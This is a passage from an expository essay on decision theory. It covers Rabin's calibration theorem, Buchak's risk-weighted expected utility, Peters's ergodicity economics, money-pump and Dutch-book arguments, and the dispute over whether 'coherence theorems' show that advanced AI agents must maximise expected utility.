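Losing a second $100 lowers her utility at least as much as losing the first. Because she would also reject the bet at lower wealth levels, each further $100 loss lowers it by at least as much as the previous loss plus a tenth of the one before that. The successive drops are therefore at least 1, 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.31 and so on, and losing $1,000 lowers her utility by at least 14.2 units in total. No prize can raise it by more than 11 units, so she would reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning a prize, however large the prize.

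Few of us know whether we would reject a bet at every wealth level, but assuming that we would reject it below some level has nearly the same effect. Stuart Armstrong's post *Risk aversion does not explain people’s betting behaviours* describes Neville, who rejects a 50–50 bet to lose $50 or gain $55 whenever he has less than $20,000. If Neville maximises the expected utility of wealth and has $15,000, he must also reject a 50–50 bet to lose $1,500 or gain $150,000.

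But any plausible utility curve for total wealth is almost straight over a small range. A commenter on the post imagined someone with $18,000 choosing between a certain $20 and a 51% chance of $40. The gamble is worth only 40 cents more on average, but that makes it the better choice under almost any curve that isn't absurd over larger sums.

Some people do make choices that look absurdly cautious. Another commenter recalled a study in which a fair number of people preferred a certain $500 to a 15% chance of $1 million, and someone identified it as Shane Frederick's from 2005. But Rabin's result is still a problem for anyone who would refuse Neville's small bet and gladly accept the large one.

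### Wealth or changes in wealth

The proof assumes that the woman has a single utility curve for her total wealth, so her choices at different wealth levels all reflect the same curve. The axioms don't require this, because they don't specify what an outcome is. The economists James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj therefore replied that Rabin had found a problem with expected utility of *wealth* but not of *income* (summarised in Schechter, 2006, *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*). If the outcome is "lose $100" instead of "own $9,900", someone can weigh losses heavily at every wealth level without having a sharply bent curve for large gains.

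Wakker (2005), in *Formalizing reference dependence and initial wealth in Rabin's calibration theorem*, answers that utility of income is prospect theory's reference point under another name, and not part of expected-utility theory. Suppose someone counts losses double and gains at face value. If she has $10,000, she refuses an even bet to lose $100 or gain $110, because the loss counts as $200. If she has $9,900 and can choose between $100 for certain and an even chance of $210 or nothing, she takes the gamble, because half of $210 is more than $100. Yet in both cases she is choosing between ending up with $10,000 for certain and an even chance of $9,900 or $10,110.

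Cox and Sadiraj are right that Rabin's theorem doesn't refute the axioms. But as Wakker's reply shows, keeping them requires treating "$10,000, after refusing a bet" and "$10,000, after accepting $100" as different outcomes. This is fine for predicting choices if we specify each person's starting point in advance. To defend the normative claim, we would need a reason to think it rational to care about the difference, and Wakker notes that theorists usually don't consider such dependence on a starting point rational.

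### The dispute over Neville

Armstrong's post calls expected-utility maximisation an excellent theory of how we should decide but "completely wrong as a descriptive theory of how humans behave". One commenter objected that utility-based models of people work fine, because we can construct one for any agent whose behaviour a computer could reproduce, as long as we allow for people caring about things other than money.

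One reply pointed out that people who explain caution about small bets say that utility is concave in money, rather than offering "a two billion line utility function". Rabin's theorem shows that this concavity explanation fails. Another reply objected that we couldn't learn anything new about what Neville would do from the commenter's function. The commenter answered that such functions still let us compare the goals of different agents, and that Neville's refusals show he wants something besides future wealth. Perhaps he wants to signal how he would behave when the stakes are higher.

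Armstrong attacked the as-if claim, with outcomes defined as total wealth. The commenter defended a different claim, that *some* utility function fits Neville. This is true for the same reason that some utility function fits Shah's twitching robot. To challenge Armstrong, the commenter would have had to work out what Neville was signalling and use that to predict which bets Neville would refuse.

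Other commenters came closer to doing this. One suspected that anyone who offers such a favourable bet knows something about the coin, and said he would happily take a similar bet if he could be sure nobody had rigged it. Neville doesn't need to be very suspicious to refuse, since the $50/$55 bet loses money on average if his chance of winning is below 47.6%. Another commenter suggested that losing a bet we could have refused is worse than just losing the money. If the regret is as bad as losing another $10, Neville should refuse to risk $50 for $55, but $10 of regret hardly matters when he could win $150,000. Both explanations are compatible with the axioms, and we could test them by changing who tosses the coin or how much is at stake.

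Another commenter doubted that Neville would keep refusing the bet. He thought a good adviser would redescribe it as an even chance of having $14,950 or $15,055, and explain the mathematics until Neville was comfortable with it. This argument defends the normative claim, which Armstrong had accepted in his first sentence.

### Buchak's risk function

Even where a concave curve predicts someone's choices well, it may give the wrong reason for them. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that someone could get less from each extra pound and still love a gamble, while someone else could value every pound equally and still dislike risk. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory that represents the two things separately. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, gives the example of a man choosing between a dull, stable job, which has a utility of 4 for him, and a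 risky start-up:

| How the start-up does | Probability | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0.20 | 1 |
| Moderately successful | 0.50 | 4 |
| Very successful | 0.29 | 6 |
| Amazingly successful | 0.01 | 7 |

We can calculate the start-up's expected utility by adding up the possible improvements, each weighted by its probability. He is sure of a utility of at least 1. He has an 80% chance of at least 3 more, a 30% chance of at least 2 more on top of that, and a 1% chance of a further 1. That gives 1 + 0.8 × 3 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.01, so an expected-utility maximiser would narrowly prefer the start-up.

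Buchak's formula for risk-weighted expected utility applies a function r to each of these chances:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

The utilities run from worst to best, and each p is the chance of doing at least that well. The function r never falls as p rises, and r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the start-up is worth 1 + 0.64 × 3 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.0001 × 1 = 3.10, and the man takes the stable job. This r values a gamble at the average utility of the worse of two independent tries. If r(p) is the square root of p, the start-up is worth 4.88 and he takes it.

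The utilities are the same in all three calculations. A cautious man and a bold one can agree about how good each result would be and still choose differently, because they give different weight to the worse results. Buchak thinks both can be rational. Ordinary expected-utility theory can represent the cautious man only by giving him different utilities.

This affects how we measure utility. In the earlier worked example, we used a single indifference to set u(B) at 0.7. If that agent squares its probabilities, u(B) is 0.49. We can't tell from one indifference which is right, but with a pair we can measure utility without assuming anything about r. Suppose someone is indifferent between a coin toss for £1,000 or £100 and one for £1,200 or nothing. She is also indifferent between a toss for £1,000 or £250 and one for £1,200 or £100. In both cases, the chance of winning £1,200 instead of £1,000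 exactly makes up for the worse result if she loses. So going from nothing to £100 is as big an improvement for her as going from £100 to £250, whatever her attitude to risk. Buchak's axioms are weaker than the usual ones, but her representation theorem shows that preferences that meet them determine a unique r, a unique probability function, and a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit.

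The theory also avoids Rabin's absurd conclusion. Someone with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally accepts an even bet only if the prize is more than three times the possible loss, so she refuses to risk $100 to win $110 but accepts a risk of $1,000 to win $5,000. In *On Risk and Rationality*, Armendt takes Rabin's theorem as strong evidence that concave utility can't fully explain ordinary risk aversion. Avoiding Rabin's conclusion is less of an advantage than it seems, however, because Safra and Segal's *Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (2008) shows that similar arguments apply to a wide range of alternatives to expected utility.

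Armendt also questions whether one risk function applies to everything a person does. Someone may be timid with her pension and bold on a mountain. If we give her a separate risk function for each area of life, the theory will fit her better but predict less, and it will have no way to handle a choice that involves both her pension and the mountain.

Defenders of expected utility might say that Buchak's outcomes leave something out, such as the man's anxiety about the start-up. She replies that they already include everything he cares about, and argues that her theory isn't just expected utility with more complicated outcomes. This is plausible, because the spread of a gamble's results is a fact about the whole gamble. We could include the spread in the description of every outcome, but then a moderate success at a risky company would be a different outcome from the same success at a safe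 one. As we saw with the mother's treat, describing outcomes this way makes many of the gambles we use to measure utility impossible.

The main disagreement is about independence. Buchak's cautious man violates it because results that two options share still affect how much he is guaranteed, so her theory can accommodate the Allais choices. Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, stresses that her dispute with Savage is normative. Buchak accepts that expected-utility maximisers are rational and denies only that everyone else is irrational. Her critics also make the money-pump argument that her agents will accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain in some series of choices.

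Repeated bets also raise some difficulty for her view. An agent with r(p) = p² who values every dollar equally refuses a single coin toss that wins $200 or loses $100, but values a package of 100 such tosses at about $4,150, because the good and bad results mostly cancel out. An agent who expects many similar bets over a lifetime therefore has a reason to accept this one, and in practice should choose more like an expected-utility maximiser. This argument doesn't apply to a choice the agent will face only once, like the start-up.

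### Peters's gamble

Ole Peters, of the London Mathematical Laboratory, thinks economists have been taking the wrong kind of average. In his best-known example, a player's wealth rises by 50% if a coin lands heads and falls by 40% if it lands tails. The average result of one round is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 times the starting wealth, a gain of 5%. But a head and a tail over two rounds multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round.

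Starting with $100, the four equally likely results of two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three out of four players have lost money. Collins discusses a series of 100 tosses in *The psychological and genes' eye view of ergodicity economics*. After 100 tosses, average wealth is about $13,150, while the median player has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players have more than they started with, and the enormous winnings of a few account for the high average.

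A process is *ergodic* if averaging over many parallel copies of it gives the same result as averaging one copy over a long time. Wealth in this game isn't ergodic. Peters argues that an individual should care about the average over time, because she lives through only one sequence of tosses. He therefore recommends maximising the long-run growth rate of wealth. In a 2019 article that Doctor and colleagues quote, he objects that expected-utility theory and its descendants make "an indiscriminate assumption of ergodicity".

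Peters's gamble is a good warning against maximising expected money, but it isn't a counterexample to expected-utility theory. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, one round changes expected utility by ½ log 1.5 + ½ log 0.6 = −0.053, so the player refuses. Even the woman with the square-root curve would refuse, though only just. Peters recognises this in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (Peters and Adamou, 2018), which shows that maximising growth is the same as maximising expected logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiply wealth, and the same as maximising expected money when they add to it. *Distinguishing Risk Preferences using Repeated Gambles* (2023) likewise treats an agent that maximises growth as an expected-utility maximiser with a particular curve.

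Doctor and colleagues reject the charge about ergodicity. They argue that only Peters's theory needs an assumption about processes over time, since expected utility can rank the options in a single choice. We can imagine results that may not happen, as we do when we carry an umbrella in case it rains, without believing in parallel universes.

Peters also applies his theory to insurance. In expected money, the buyer's gain is the seller's loss, so he asks why both would sign the contract. He considers "risk aversion" little more than a new label for the puzzle. Suppose someone has a 5% chance each round of losing 95% of her wealth. Her average loss is 4.75% of her wealth, but full insurance improves her long-run growth at any price up to about 13.9%. An insurer that is rich enough can also grow faster by charging a price between those two figures. However, expected-utility theory gives the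 same maximum price for a buyer with logarithmic utility.

The two theories differ about where the curve comes from. For an expected-utility theorist, it describes what a person happens to prefer, and two people in the same situation may have different curves. For Peters, the situation determines the curve, so the same person should be cautious when gains multiply and indifferent to risk when they add. This makes his theory easier to test, but it also rules out preferences that seem sensible. Doctor and colleagues imagine someone with $10,000 choosing between two processes, each lasting three rounds. In the first, every round divides her wealth by 1,000, leaving her with a tiny fraction of a cent. In the second, each round multiplies her wealth by 10, except for a one in 10,000 chance that it divides her wealth by 10²⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Her chance of ending with $10 million is over 99.9%. The possible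 loss in the second process is so extreme that the first has the higher growth rate, but almost everyone would choose the second.

Peters could answer that three rounds aren't the long run, and that the disaster would eventually happen. But then he would need to say how many rounds are enough, and most people face a limited number of important financial gambles. The example is an equally strong objection to the view that rational people must have logarithmic utility. Expected-utility theory allows a different curve, on which no loss of money is *that* bad.

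*Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (Meder et al., 2021) tested whether people adjust to the situation as Peters predicts. It compared choices between gambles that added to participants' wealth with choices between gambles that multiplied it. People were more cautious when the gambles multiplied wealth, and their estimated curves were close to those that maximise growth. Doctor and colleagues, who had seen an early version, objected that the analysis wrongly treated each choice as if it paid out immediately. Participants made 312 choices in each part, but only ten, chosen at random, counted towards a single final payment. The critics also argued that multiplicative gambles are harder to evaluate, which could make people cautious for reasons unrelated to growth.

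In *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues (2022) asked people to state their choices with or without time pressure. Vanhoyweghen reports in *The Brussels experiment* that people in a hurry tended to choose in line with long-run growth, while people with more time could be misled. If so, the caution doesn't come from careful calculation. A rough habit of avoiding large losses might produce the same choices.

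The newest experiment addresses part of Doctor and colleagues' first objection. In *Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk*, Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues (2026) updated participants' wealth after every choice and used real stakes. They preregistered their analyses and found strong evidence that people change how much risk they take when the rules for gains and losses change. Peters co-wrote the paper, so an independent replication would be useful.

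This is evidence against a model that applies one fixed curve to each bet separately. It is weaker evidence against expected-utility theory, because someone with a fixed utility curve for her *final* wealth may also have reason to treat the two games differently. When gains and losses add up, they mostly cancel out over a long series of small bets, so she can take more risk on each. The last round would be a better test. With no bets left after it, she should make the same choice in both games if the possible final sums are the same, while Peters's theory still predicts more caution in the game where gains multiply.

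## What theorems and money pumps prove about avoiding loss

Buchak's critics say that the agents in her theory, who violate independence, will accept a sure loss in some series of choices. People have made similar arguments for the other axioms. If these arguments work, we have a reason to satisfy the axioms even if we don't find them attractive, because anyone who violates them will sometimes give up something they want for nothing.

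According to EJT, the pen name of the philosopher Elliott Thornley, Steve Omohundro brought this idea into AI safety in 2007. Omohundro tried to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the assumption that a system has no "vulnerabilities", meaning flaws that make it lose resources for no benefit. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) argues for the same idea with a series of examples. EJT sets out the argument like this:

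1. Unless we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced artificial agents won't pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent sufficiently advanced artificial agents as maximising expected utility.

Yudkowsky qualifies the second premise. Perfect consistency usually takes too much computation, so he expects only that we wouldn't be able to spot a very intelligent machine's mistakes. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the first premise.

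An agent can pursue a dominated strategy without anyone tricking it. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples for nothing. Her first trade made sense only if an orange was worth at least 4 apples to her, but she then sold two oranges for less.

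The essay applies the same reasoning to Robert, a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he spends $1 million on a transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save more lives with less money. If he can't save more lives by moving money around, his choices will fit a single price per life, such as $500,000. The fit is only approximate if some options are too large for his remaining budget. Robert doesn't need to have a price in mind. If none of his options costs between $500,000 and $600,000 per life, his choices fit $510,000 and $590,000 equally well.

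### A pump for circular preferences

Suppose a woman prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She would pay a cent to swap any slice for one she prefers.

| Trade | Slice she now has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Mushroom | Nothing |
| Mushroom for pineapple | Pineapple | 1 cent |
| Pineapple for onion | Onion | 2 cents |
| Onion for mushroom | Mushroom | 3 cents |

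She is back where she started, but three cents poorer. In Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, the agent pays for only one of the trades, which is enough to leave it worse off. An agent can also lose something other than money. In Omohundro's version, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will waste a lot of time in taxis.

The woman could rank the three toppings in any of six orders and avoid this loss, so the argument doesn't establish which pizza she should like best.

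She could also avoid it by thinking ahead. If she knows about all three offers, she can predict that she would accept the last one, so buying the onion slice would leave her with mushroom. She prefers pineapple to mushroom, so she stops after the first trade. She has paid one cent for a slice she prefers to her original one.

However, a different series of offers makes her lose money even if she thinks ahead. She can buy an onion slice for a cent now, or wait. If she waits, she can take a free pineapple slice or wait again. If she waits again, she can choose between a free mushroom slice and a free onion slice. She knows that she would choose mushroom at the end, so after waiting once she would take the pineapple slice instead. Waiting now therefore means getting pineapple, and she would rather pay a cent for onion, so she buys a slice that she could have had for free by waiting twice.

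These pumps work against circular preferences, but transitivity also forbids preferring A to B and B to C while being indifferent between A and C. A commenter on EJT's post described a pump for this case. The agent starts with C, pays $1 for B, pays $1 more for A, and then accepts $1 to go back to C, for a net loss of $1. EJT agreed, but replied that the pump doesn't work if the agent has a preferential gap between A and C, since a dollar may not be enough to make it switch back to C. A full defence of transitivity therefore seems to depend on completeness.

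### A pump for violating independence

People with the usual Allais preferences also end up wanting to abandon a plan in Luce's two-stage version, where they first learn whether they hold one of tickets 12–100. They plan to take the certain million in the first problem and the gamble on $5 million in the second. But once they know that they hold one of tickets 1–11, the two problems are identical. They will want to abandon their plan in the second problem if they now prefer the million, or in the first if they prefer the gamble.

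*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* uses slightly different gambles to turn this change of mind into a loss. Someone is about to toss a coin. Heads pays nothing. Tails pays $1 million if a switch is set to A, or gives a 90% chance of $5 million if it is set to B. The switch starts at A, and moving it costs a cent.

Before the toss, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B gives a 45% chance of $5 million. People with Allais preferences want B. After the coin lands tails, A gives $1 million for certain, so they want A. What happens next depends on how the agent treats its later choices:

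| Agent | Before the toss | If the coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores its later choices | Pays a cent to move the switch to B | Pays a cent to move it back to A |
| Foresees its later choices | Leaves the switch at A | Leaves it at A |
| Binds itself to a plan | Pays a cent to move the switch to B | Leaves it at B |

The agent that ignores its later choices loses one cent if the coin lands heads and two cents if it lands tails, and gets nothing in return. Either way, it would have done better to leave the switch alone.

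If the agent foresees its later choices, it avoids this loss, but only by giving up the gamble it prefers before the toss. It may therefore pay someone to stop it from changing its mind. Suppose it pays $1,000 to have the switch moved to B and glued there. Its strategy is still dominated, because it could have had the same gamble for a cent by moving the switch and leaving it alone.

The agent that binds itself, without any outside device, gets the gamble it wanted and pays only a cent for it. But after tails, it turns down a guaranteed million that it would have accepted if offered the same choice without the coin toss.

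Yudkowsky writes that failing to fit expected-utility theory "does always correspond to employing dominated strategies". The agent that binds itself looks like a counterexample, because it has Allais preferences about money but doesn't waste any.

### What the pumps assume

The binding agent avoids a loss because it takes its past into account when it chooses. A money-pump argument has to assume that agents don't do this, and it also needs assumptions about what the agent knows and how it describes the outcomes.

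*The agent knows which trades are coming.* Without this assumption, a loss may show only that the agent was badly informed. Suppose someone turns down $10 because she expects her next choice to be between $9 and $11. It turns out to be between $8 and $9, so she ends up with $9. Her preferences are fine, and even a perfect expected-utility maximiser could lose money this way.

The assumption is reasonable for judging whether her preferences are rational, but less so for predicting what a real agent will do. EJT makes it in his post, but said in the later discussion that he had become less convinced it was suitable for predicting advanced AI. Without the assumption, some pumps work better because the agent can no longer foresee them, but losses become a poorer guide to what is wrong with the agent's preferences. Another commenter pointed out that a superintelligence might forecast well enough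 to avoid most situations in which anyone could pump it.

*The agent reasons backwards from its later choices.* This lets the woman in the pizza example escape the first series of offers, but it also leads her to pay for onion in the second, so foresight protects against only some money pumps.

Johan Gustafsson, a philosopher who defends money-pump arguments, uses the name Decision-Tree Separability for the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available to the agent. The binding agent violates this principle by sticking to B because of a plan it made when heads was still possible.

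Gustafsson argues against this way of choosing. Once the coin has landed tails, it is hard to see why the agent should give up a certain million because the coin might have landed heads. But keeping to an earlier plan is sometimes useful. In Derek Parfit's hitchhiker example, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he can tell that the traveller will pay him when they reach town. Once there, the traveller would rather keep the money, so the driver leaves him behind unless the traveller can bind himself to pay.

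An agent with circular preferences could also refuse any trade that completes a money pump. The woman with the pizza could remember that she started with mushroom and refuse to buy it back, which would save her a cent but leave her with an onion slice when she prefers mushroom. EJT argues that agents with preferential gaps can follow a similar policy without acting against any preference. If so, completeness would be much harder to defend.

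Suppose an agent pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla, ending with the flavour it started with. If it cares only about flavours, it has wasted its money, but if it cares about the sequence of trades, it may have got what it paid for. EJT uses this example against commenters who say that only an agent's outward behaviour matters. We can't tell whether the behaviour is wasteful until we specify what the agent's preferences are about.

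The switch example has the same difficulty. Someone might value the feeling of being certain to get the million. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* admits that such a feeling can be worth something and that it doesn't fit the formal theory. But the essay doubts that one minute of reassurance is worth giving up the chance of $5 million. It suggests asking whether the extra $4 million would improve our lives at least one-ninth as much as the first million. If we set u(0) = 0, the 90% chance of $5 million is better than the certain million when

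0.9u(5) > u(1), or u(5) − u(1) > u(1)/9.

This is sensible advice for someone checking their own choice, and it may change the mind of a person who was thinking mainly about the feeling of certainty. It doesn't show that caring about having turned down a certain million is irrational, especially if the regret would last for years.

### Schwarz's objection

The last assumption causes a more general problem. In *Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?*, Schwarz considers a two-step argument for the theory. The first step is that anyone who doesn't maximise expected utility violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The second is that anyone who violates the axioms is disposed to make series of choices that leave them worse off than they could have been. Schwarz asks whether this argument can support the theory as a general rule for everyone, whatever they want, and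 finds a difficulty with each step.

The first step assumes that we have preferences over every lottery on the outcomes. But if an outcome has to include everything we care about, many of these lotteries are impossible, as we saw with the mother's treat. The mother violates the axioms by failing to rank them, but nobody can offer her an impossible gamble, so she need never lose anything as a result.

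The second step usually requires the same outcome to appear in several places, which may be impossible if the agent cares about how it reached an outcome. For such an agent, mushroom pizza after refusing two trades is a different outcome from mushroom pizza after making three, so a money pump that equates them doesn't show that the agent has lost anything.

Schwarz suggests a repair that starts with someone who cares only about money. She always prefers to be richer, and she is indifferent between any two possible worlds in which she is equally rich. For her, the lotteries make sense and the same outcome can recur. A decision rule that leads her into an avoidable loss is a bad rule for her. Philosophers in other debates already test general rules by asking what someone with very simple aims would do if she followed them.

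Schwarz then adds an argument from simplicity. Whatever the correct general rule is, it must agree with expected-utility theory in this woman's case. Expected-utility theory is plausibly the simplest rule that does, so we have some reason to accept it for everyone else. He presents this as a sketch and says many details are missing.

One missing detail is what her utilities represent. Suppose she values every dollar equally but ranks gambles by the average square root of her wealth. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms and no money pump works on her, yet she doesn't maximise the expected value of what she wants. Schwarz tries to avoid this problem by fixing only how she ranks amounts of money and deriving her utilities from her choices. Buchak would object that this confuses how much she values money with her attitude to risk. Schwarz's repair also doesn't explain what is wrong with an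 agent that binds itself to a plan, because such an agent can care only about money and still avoid every sure loss.

### What the cited theorems say

Yudkowsky doesn't claim to have proved anything with pizzas and switches. A footnote to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* describes them as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", and the essay refers readers to harder mathematics for the proofs. EJT looked up the theorems that people usually cite:

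| Theorem or argument | What it assumes | What it concludes | What it says about dominated strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | Preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms | The agent ranks lotteries by expected utility | Nothing |
| Savage | Preferences among acts satisfy his axioms | The agent ranks acts by expected utility, using probabilities derived from its preferences | Nothing |
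| Bolker and Jeffrey | Preferences over propositions satisfy their axioms | The agent ranks propositions by average desirability | Nothing |
| Dutch book arguments | The agent bets at prices set by its degrees of belief | Beliefs that break the rules of probability expose it to a sure loss | Only that bad beliefs can lead to them |
| Cox | Degrees of belief meet certain conditions | They have the same structure as probabilities | Nothing |
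| Complete class theorem | The agent has complete and transitive preferences over what each policy achieves in each situation | Policies that avoid domination maximise expected utility for some probabilities | Which policies avoid them, given those preferences |

Dutch book arguments work much like money pumps. Suppose someone thinks a coin has a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails. We offer her 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails, in return for one apple. By her calculation, the offer is worth 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so she accepts and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple.

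A similar argument supports the usual rule for conditional probability. Imagine a bookmaker who buys and sells three kinds of ticket, each of which pays $1 if it wins. The first costs 60 cents and wins if it rains. The second costs 70 cents and wins if it rains and the train is late, but the seller refunds the price if it stays dry. The third costs 20 cents and also wins if it rains and the train is late, with no refund. The first two prices imply that the third should cost 0.6 × 0.7 = 42 cents. If we sell him ten of each of the first two tickets and buy ten of the third, we make $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether or not the train is late.

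Yudkowsky admits that a real bookmaker wouldn't buy and sell bets at the same price, partly because customers may know something the bookmaker doesn't. Even if we accept the Dutch book argument, it concerns only beliefs. The woman with circular pizza preferences can still have consistent beliefs about every coin and train.

### The complete class theorem

Yudkowsky thinks that the real argument for expected utility is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, though he says he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. A small example shows roughly how it works. A stallholder has to decide what to sell before she knows the weather, and we already know how much utility she would get in each case:

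| What she sells | Sunny | Rainy |
|---|---|---|
| Ice cream | 10 | 0 |
| Umbrellas | 0 | 10 |
| Newspapers | 4 | 4 |

Newspapers are never her best choice. Ice cream has an expected utility of at least 5 if the chance of sun is at least a half, and umbrellas do otherwise. Tossing a coin to choose between ice cream and umbrellas gives her an average of 5 whatever the weather, so it dominates selling newspapers.

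Now suppose that newspapers give her 6 in either kind of weather. No other option dominates them, and they maximise expected utility if she thinks the chance of sun is between 40% and 60%. The theorem shows that, in general, if no available policy dominates hers, then hers maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities.

This impressive result connects expected utility with avoiding domination, but it gives us only her probabilities, not her utilities. To draw up the table, we had to assume that she could score every result on a single scale. If she couldn't say how selling umbrellas compares with selling newspapers on a rainy day, we would have no number to write down. EJT therefore argues that the theorem can't show that an agent with incomplete preferences will pursue dominated strategies. We also valued the coin toss at the average of its two results, so we were already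 using expected utility for gambles with known odds.

### The dispute over "coherence theorems"

In "There are no coherence theorems", EJT concludes that none of these theorems establishes the first premise of the coherence argument, because none shows that every agent we can't represent as an expected-utility maximiser is liable to pursue dominated strategies. The post's title annoyed several readers.

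Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that the theorems obviously exist and have something to do with coherence. He compared the title to saying there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the best-known one, Kenneth Arrow's, makes assumptions that some voting systems don't meet. For Habryka, a coherence theorem is roughly any theorem showing that an agent following certain principles will have a certain property.

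This part of the dispute is about what "coherence theorem" means. EJT accepts that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is one in Habryka's sense, but the argument requires a theorem about dominated strategies, and theirs is not. One critic of the post supplied a narrow theorem of that kind. Suppose an agent has a fixed price for every possible swap, and no loop of swaps takes money from it. If it would pay to go from A to B and from B to C, it must demand payment to go from C back to A. Otherwise the prices around the loop would add up to more than zero, and we could pump it for money. This theorem about avoiding loss rules out only circular preferences, and by giving the agent a price for every swap, it assumes away the preferential gaps that EJT was asking about.

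Habryka also doubted that the writers EJT criticised had made such a strong claim. He said that almost nobody believes every advanced AI must fit expected-utility theory exactly, and that a very powerful system could fit it everywhere except in one trivial matter that never comes up.

EJT replied that he was attacking the weaker claim that every agent that doesn't fit the theory would pursue a dominated strategy in *some* situation. Omohundro and Yudkowsky do seem to have made that claim. Omohundro wrote that a system can always represent its preferences with expected utility unless it has vulnerabilities, and Yudkowsky used the word "always" in the sentence about dominated strategies quoted earlier. Habryka is right that Yudkowsky's predictions about machines are more cautious. In his essay, Yudkowsky asks only how an advanced machine might look to us "by default" and "at least approximately".

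Much of the confusion comes from the word "liable". Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, says that agents who don't maximise expected utility will make worse choices in some situations, "though they may not arise". Habryka took this as evidence that defenders of coherence arguments already knew the arguments' limits. EJT answered that his objection was different. An agent may be safe from money pumps because nobody ever offers it the wrong trades, or because no series of trades would work on it. If an agent of the second kind can exist without fitting expected-utility theory, the first premise is false even if we count every imaginable situation.

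Yudkowsky joined the discussion and tried to supply the missing proof by combining the cyclic pump for transitivity, a short argument for completeness, and the complete class theorem. He said he cared about domination, not about whether we could represent an agent in a certain way, and asked EJT to describe something an agent would actually do that was incoherent but not dominated. He suggested that without an example, EJT might as well point to a rock, which nobody can exploit because it has no preferences.

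EJT answered that a rock isn't an example of incomplete preferences, because we can represent it as indifferent between everything. His own example was an agent that prefers A to a slightly worse version of A but has a preferential gap between B and each version of A. A better title wouldn't have settled the substantive question of whether such an agent can always avoid domination.

It also matters how far the agents that avoid dominated strategies depart from expected-utility theory. If they were all like Habryka's powerful system with one trivial quirk, the first premise would be false but the conclusion would be nearly true. EJT thinks an agent can have any number of preferential gaps and still avoid dominated strategies, and that one with many gaps may behave very differently from an expected-utility maximiser.

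### Gustafsson's case for the axioms

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. He concludes that rationality requires us to satisfy them. This is a version of the normative claim, not a prediction that anyone will satisfy them.

In the pizza example, the woman knows every offer and still pays for an onion slice she could have had for free, so her series of choices is irrational. Gustafsson assumes that an irrational series must contain at least one irrational choice. If options that are no longer available don't matter, we have to judge each choice by the options she still had. Since she followed her preferences at every step, the fault seems to lie in those preferences.

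Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if they would force their owner into such a loss in some possible situation, even if no one ever makes her those offers. Grace's remark that the situations may not arise is therefore no objection to him. It is a serious objection to the prediction that an artificial agent will change its preferences to avoid losses, because an agent gains nothing by protecting itself from offers it will never get.

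EJT also points out that Gustafsson can argue that a rational agent *shouldn't* care about options that are no longer available, but someone predicting how advanced agents will behave has to argue that they *won't* let such options affect their choices. An agent that remembers what it turned down and avoids ending up with something worse would falsify the prediction, even if Gustafsson were right to call it irrational.

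The normative argument has weak points too. Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness, so someone who successfully rejects completeness also escapes the other pumps as he states them. One commenter on EJT's post asked why the woman should give up her circular preferences instead of her preference for keeping her money. The pump shows that the two conflict, but she might care much more about pizza than about a cent. Another commenter argued that if her preferences are circular, she will have some reason to regret any slice she picks, so ending up with a regrettable one isn't obviously irrational. Gustafsson needs the further principle that letting someone pump us is irrational, which most people will accept when the loss is completely pointless. It is less obvious that she should change what she wants to avoid a small loss she may never face.

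## Agents that leave some options unranked

Gustafsson's case depends heavily on completeness, because he takes it for granted when he argues for each of the other three axioms. An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap between two options, which means that it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. A gap and indifference may be hard to tell apart, because in both cases the agent prefers neither option.

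### The egg and the wedding album

Suppose two pots each contain ten one-dollar bills, and a woman has no preference between them. If we add an eleventh bill to one pot, she'll want that one. If we instead remove a bill from one, she'll want the other. We can tell she was indifferent between the original pots because even the slightest change to either gives her a preference.

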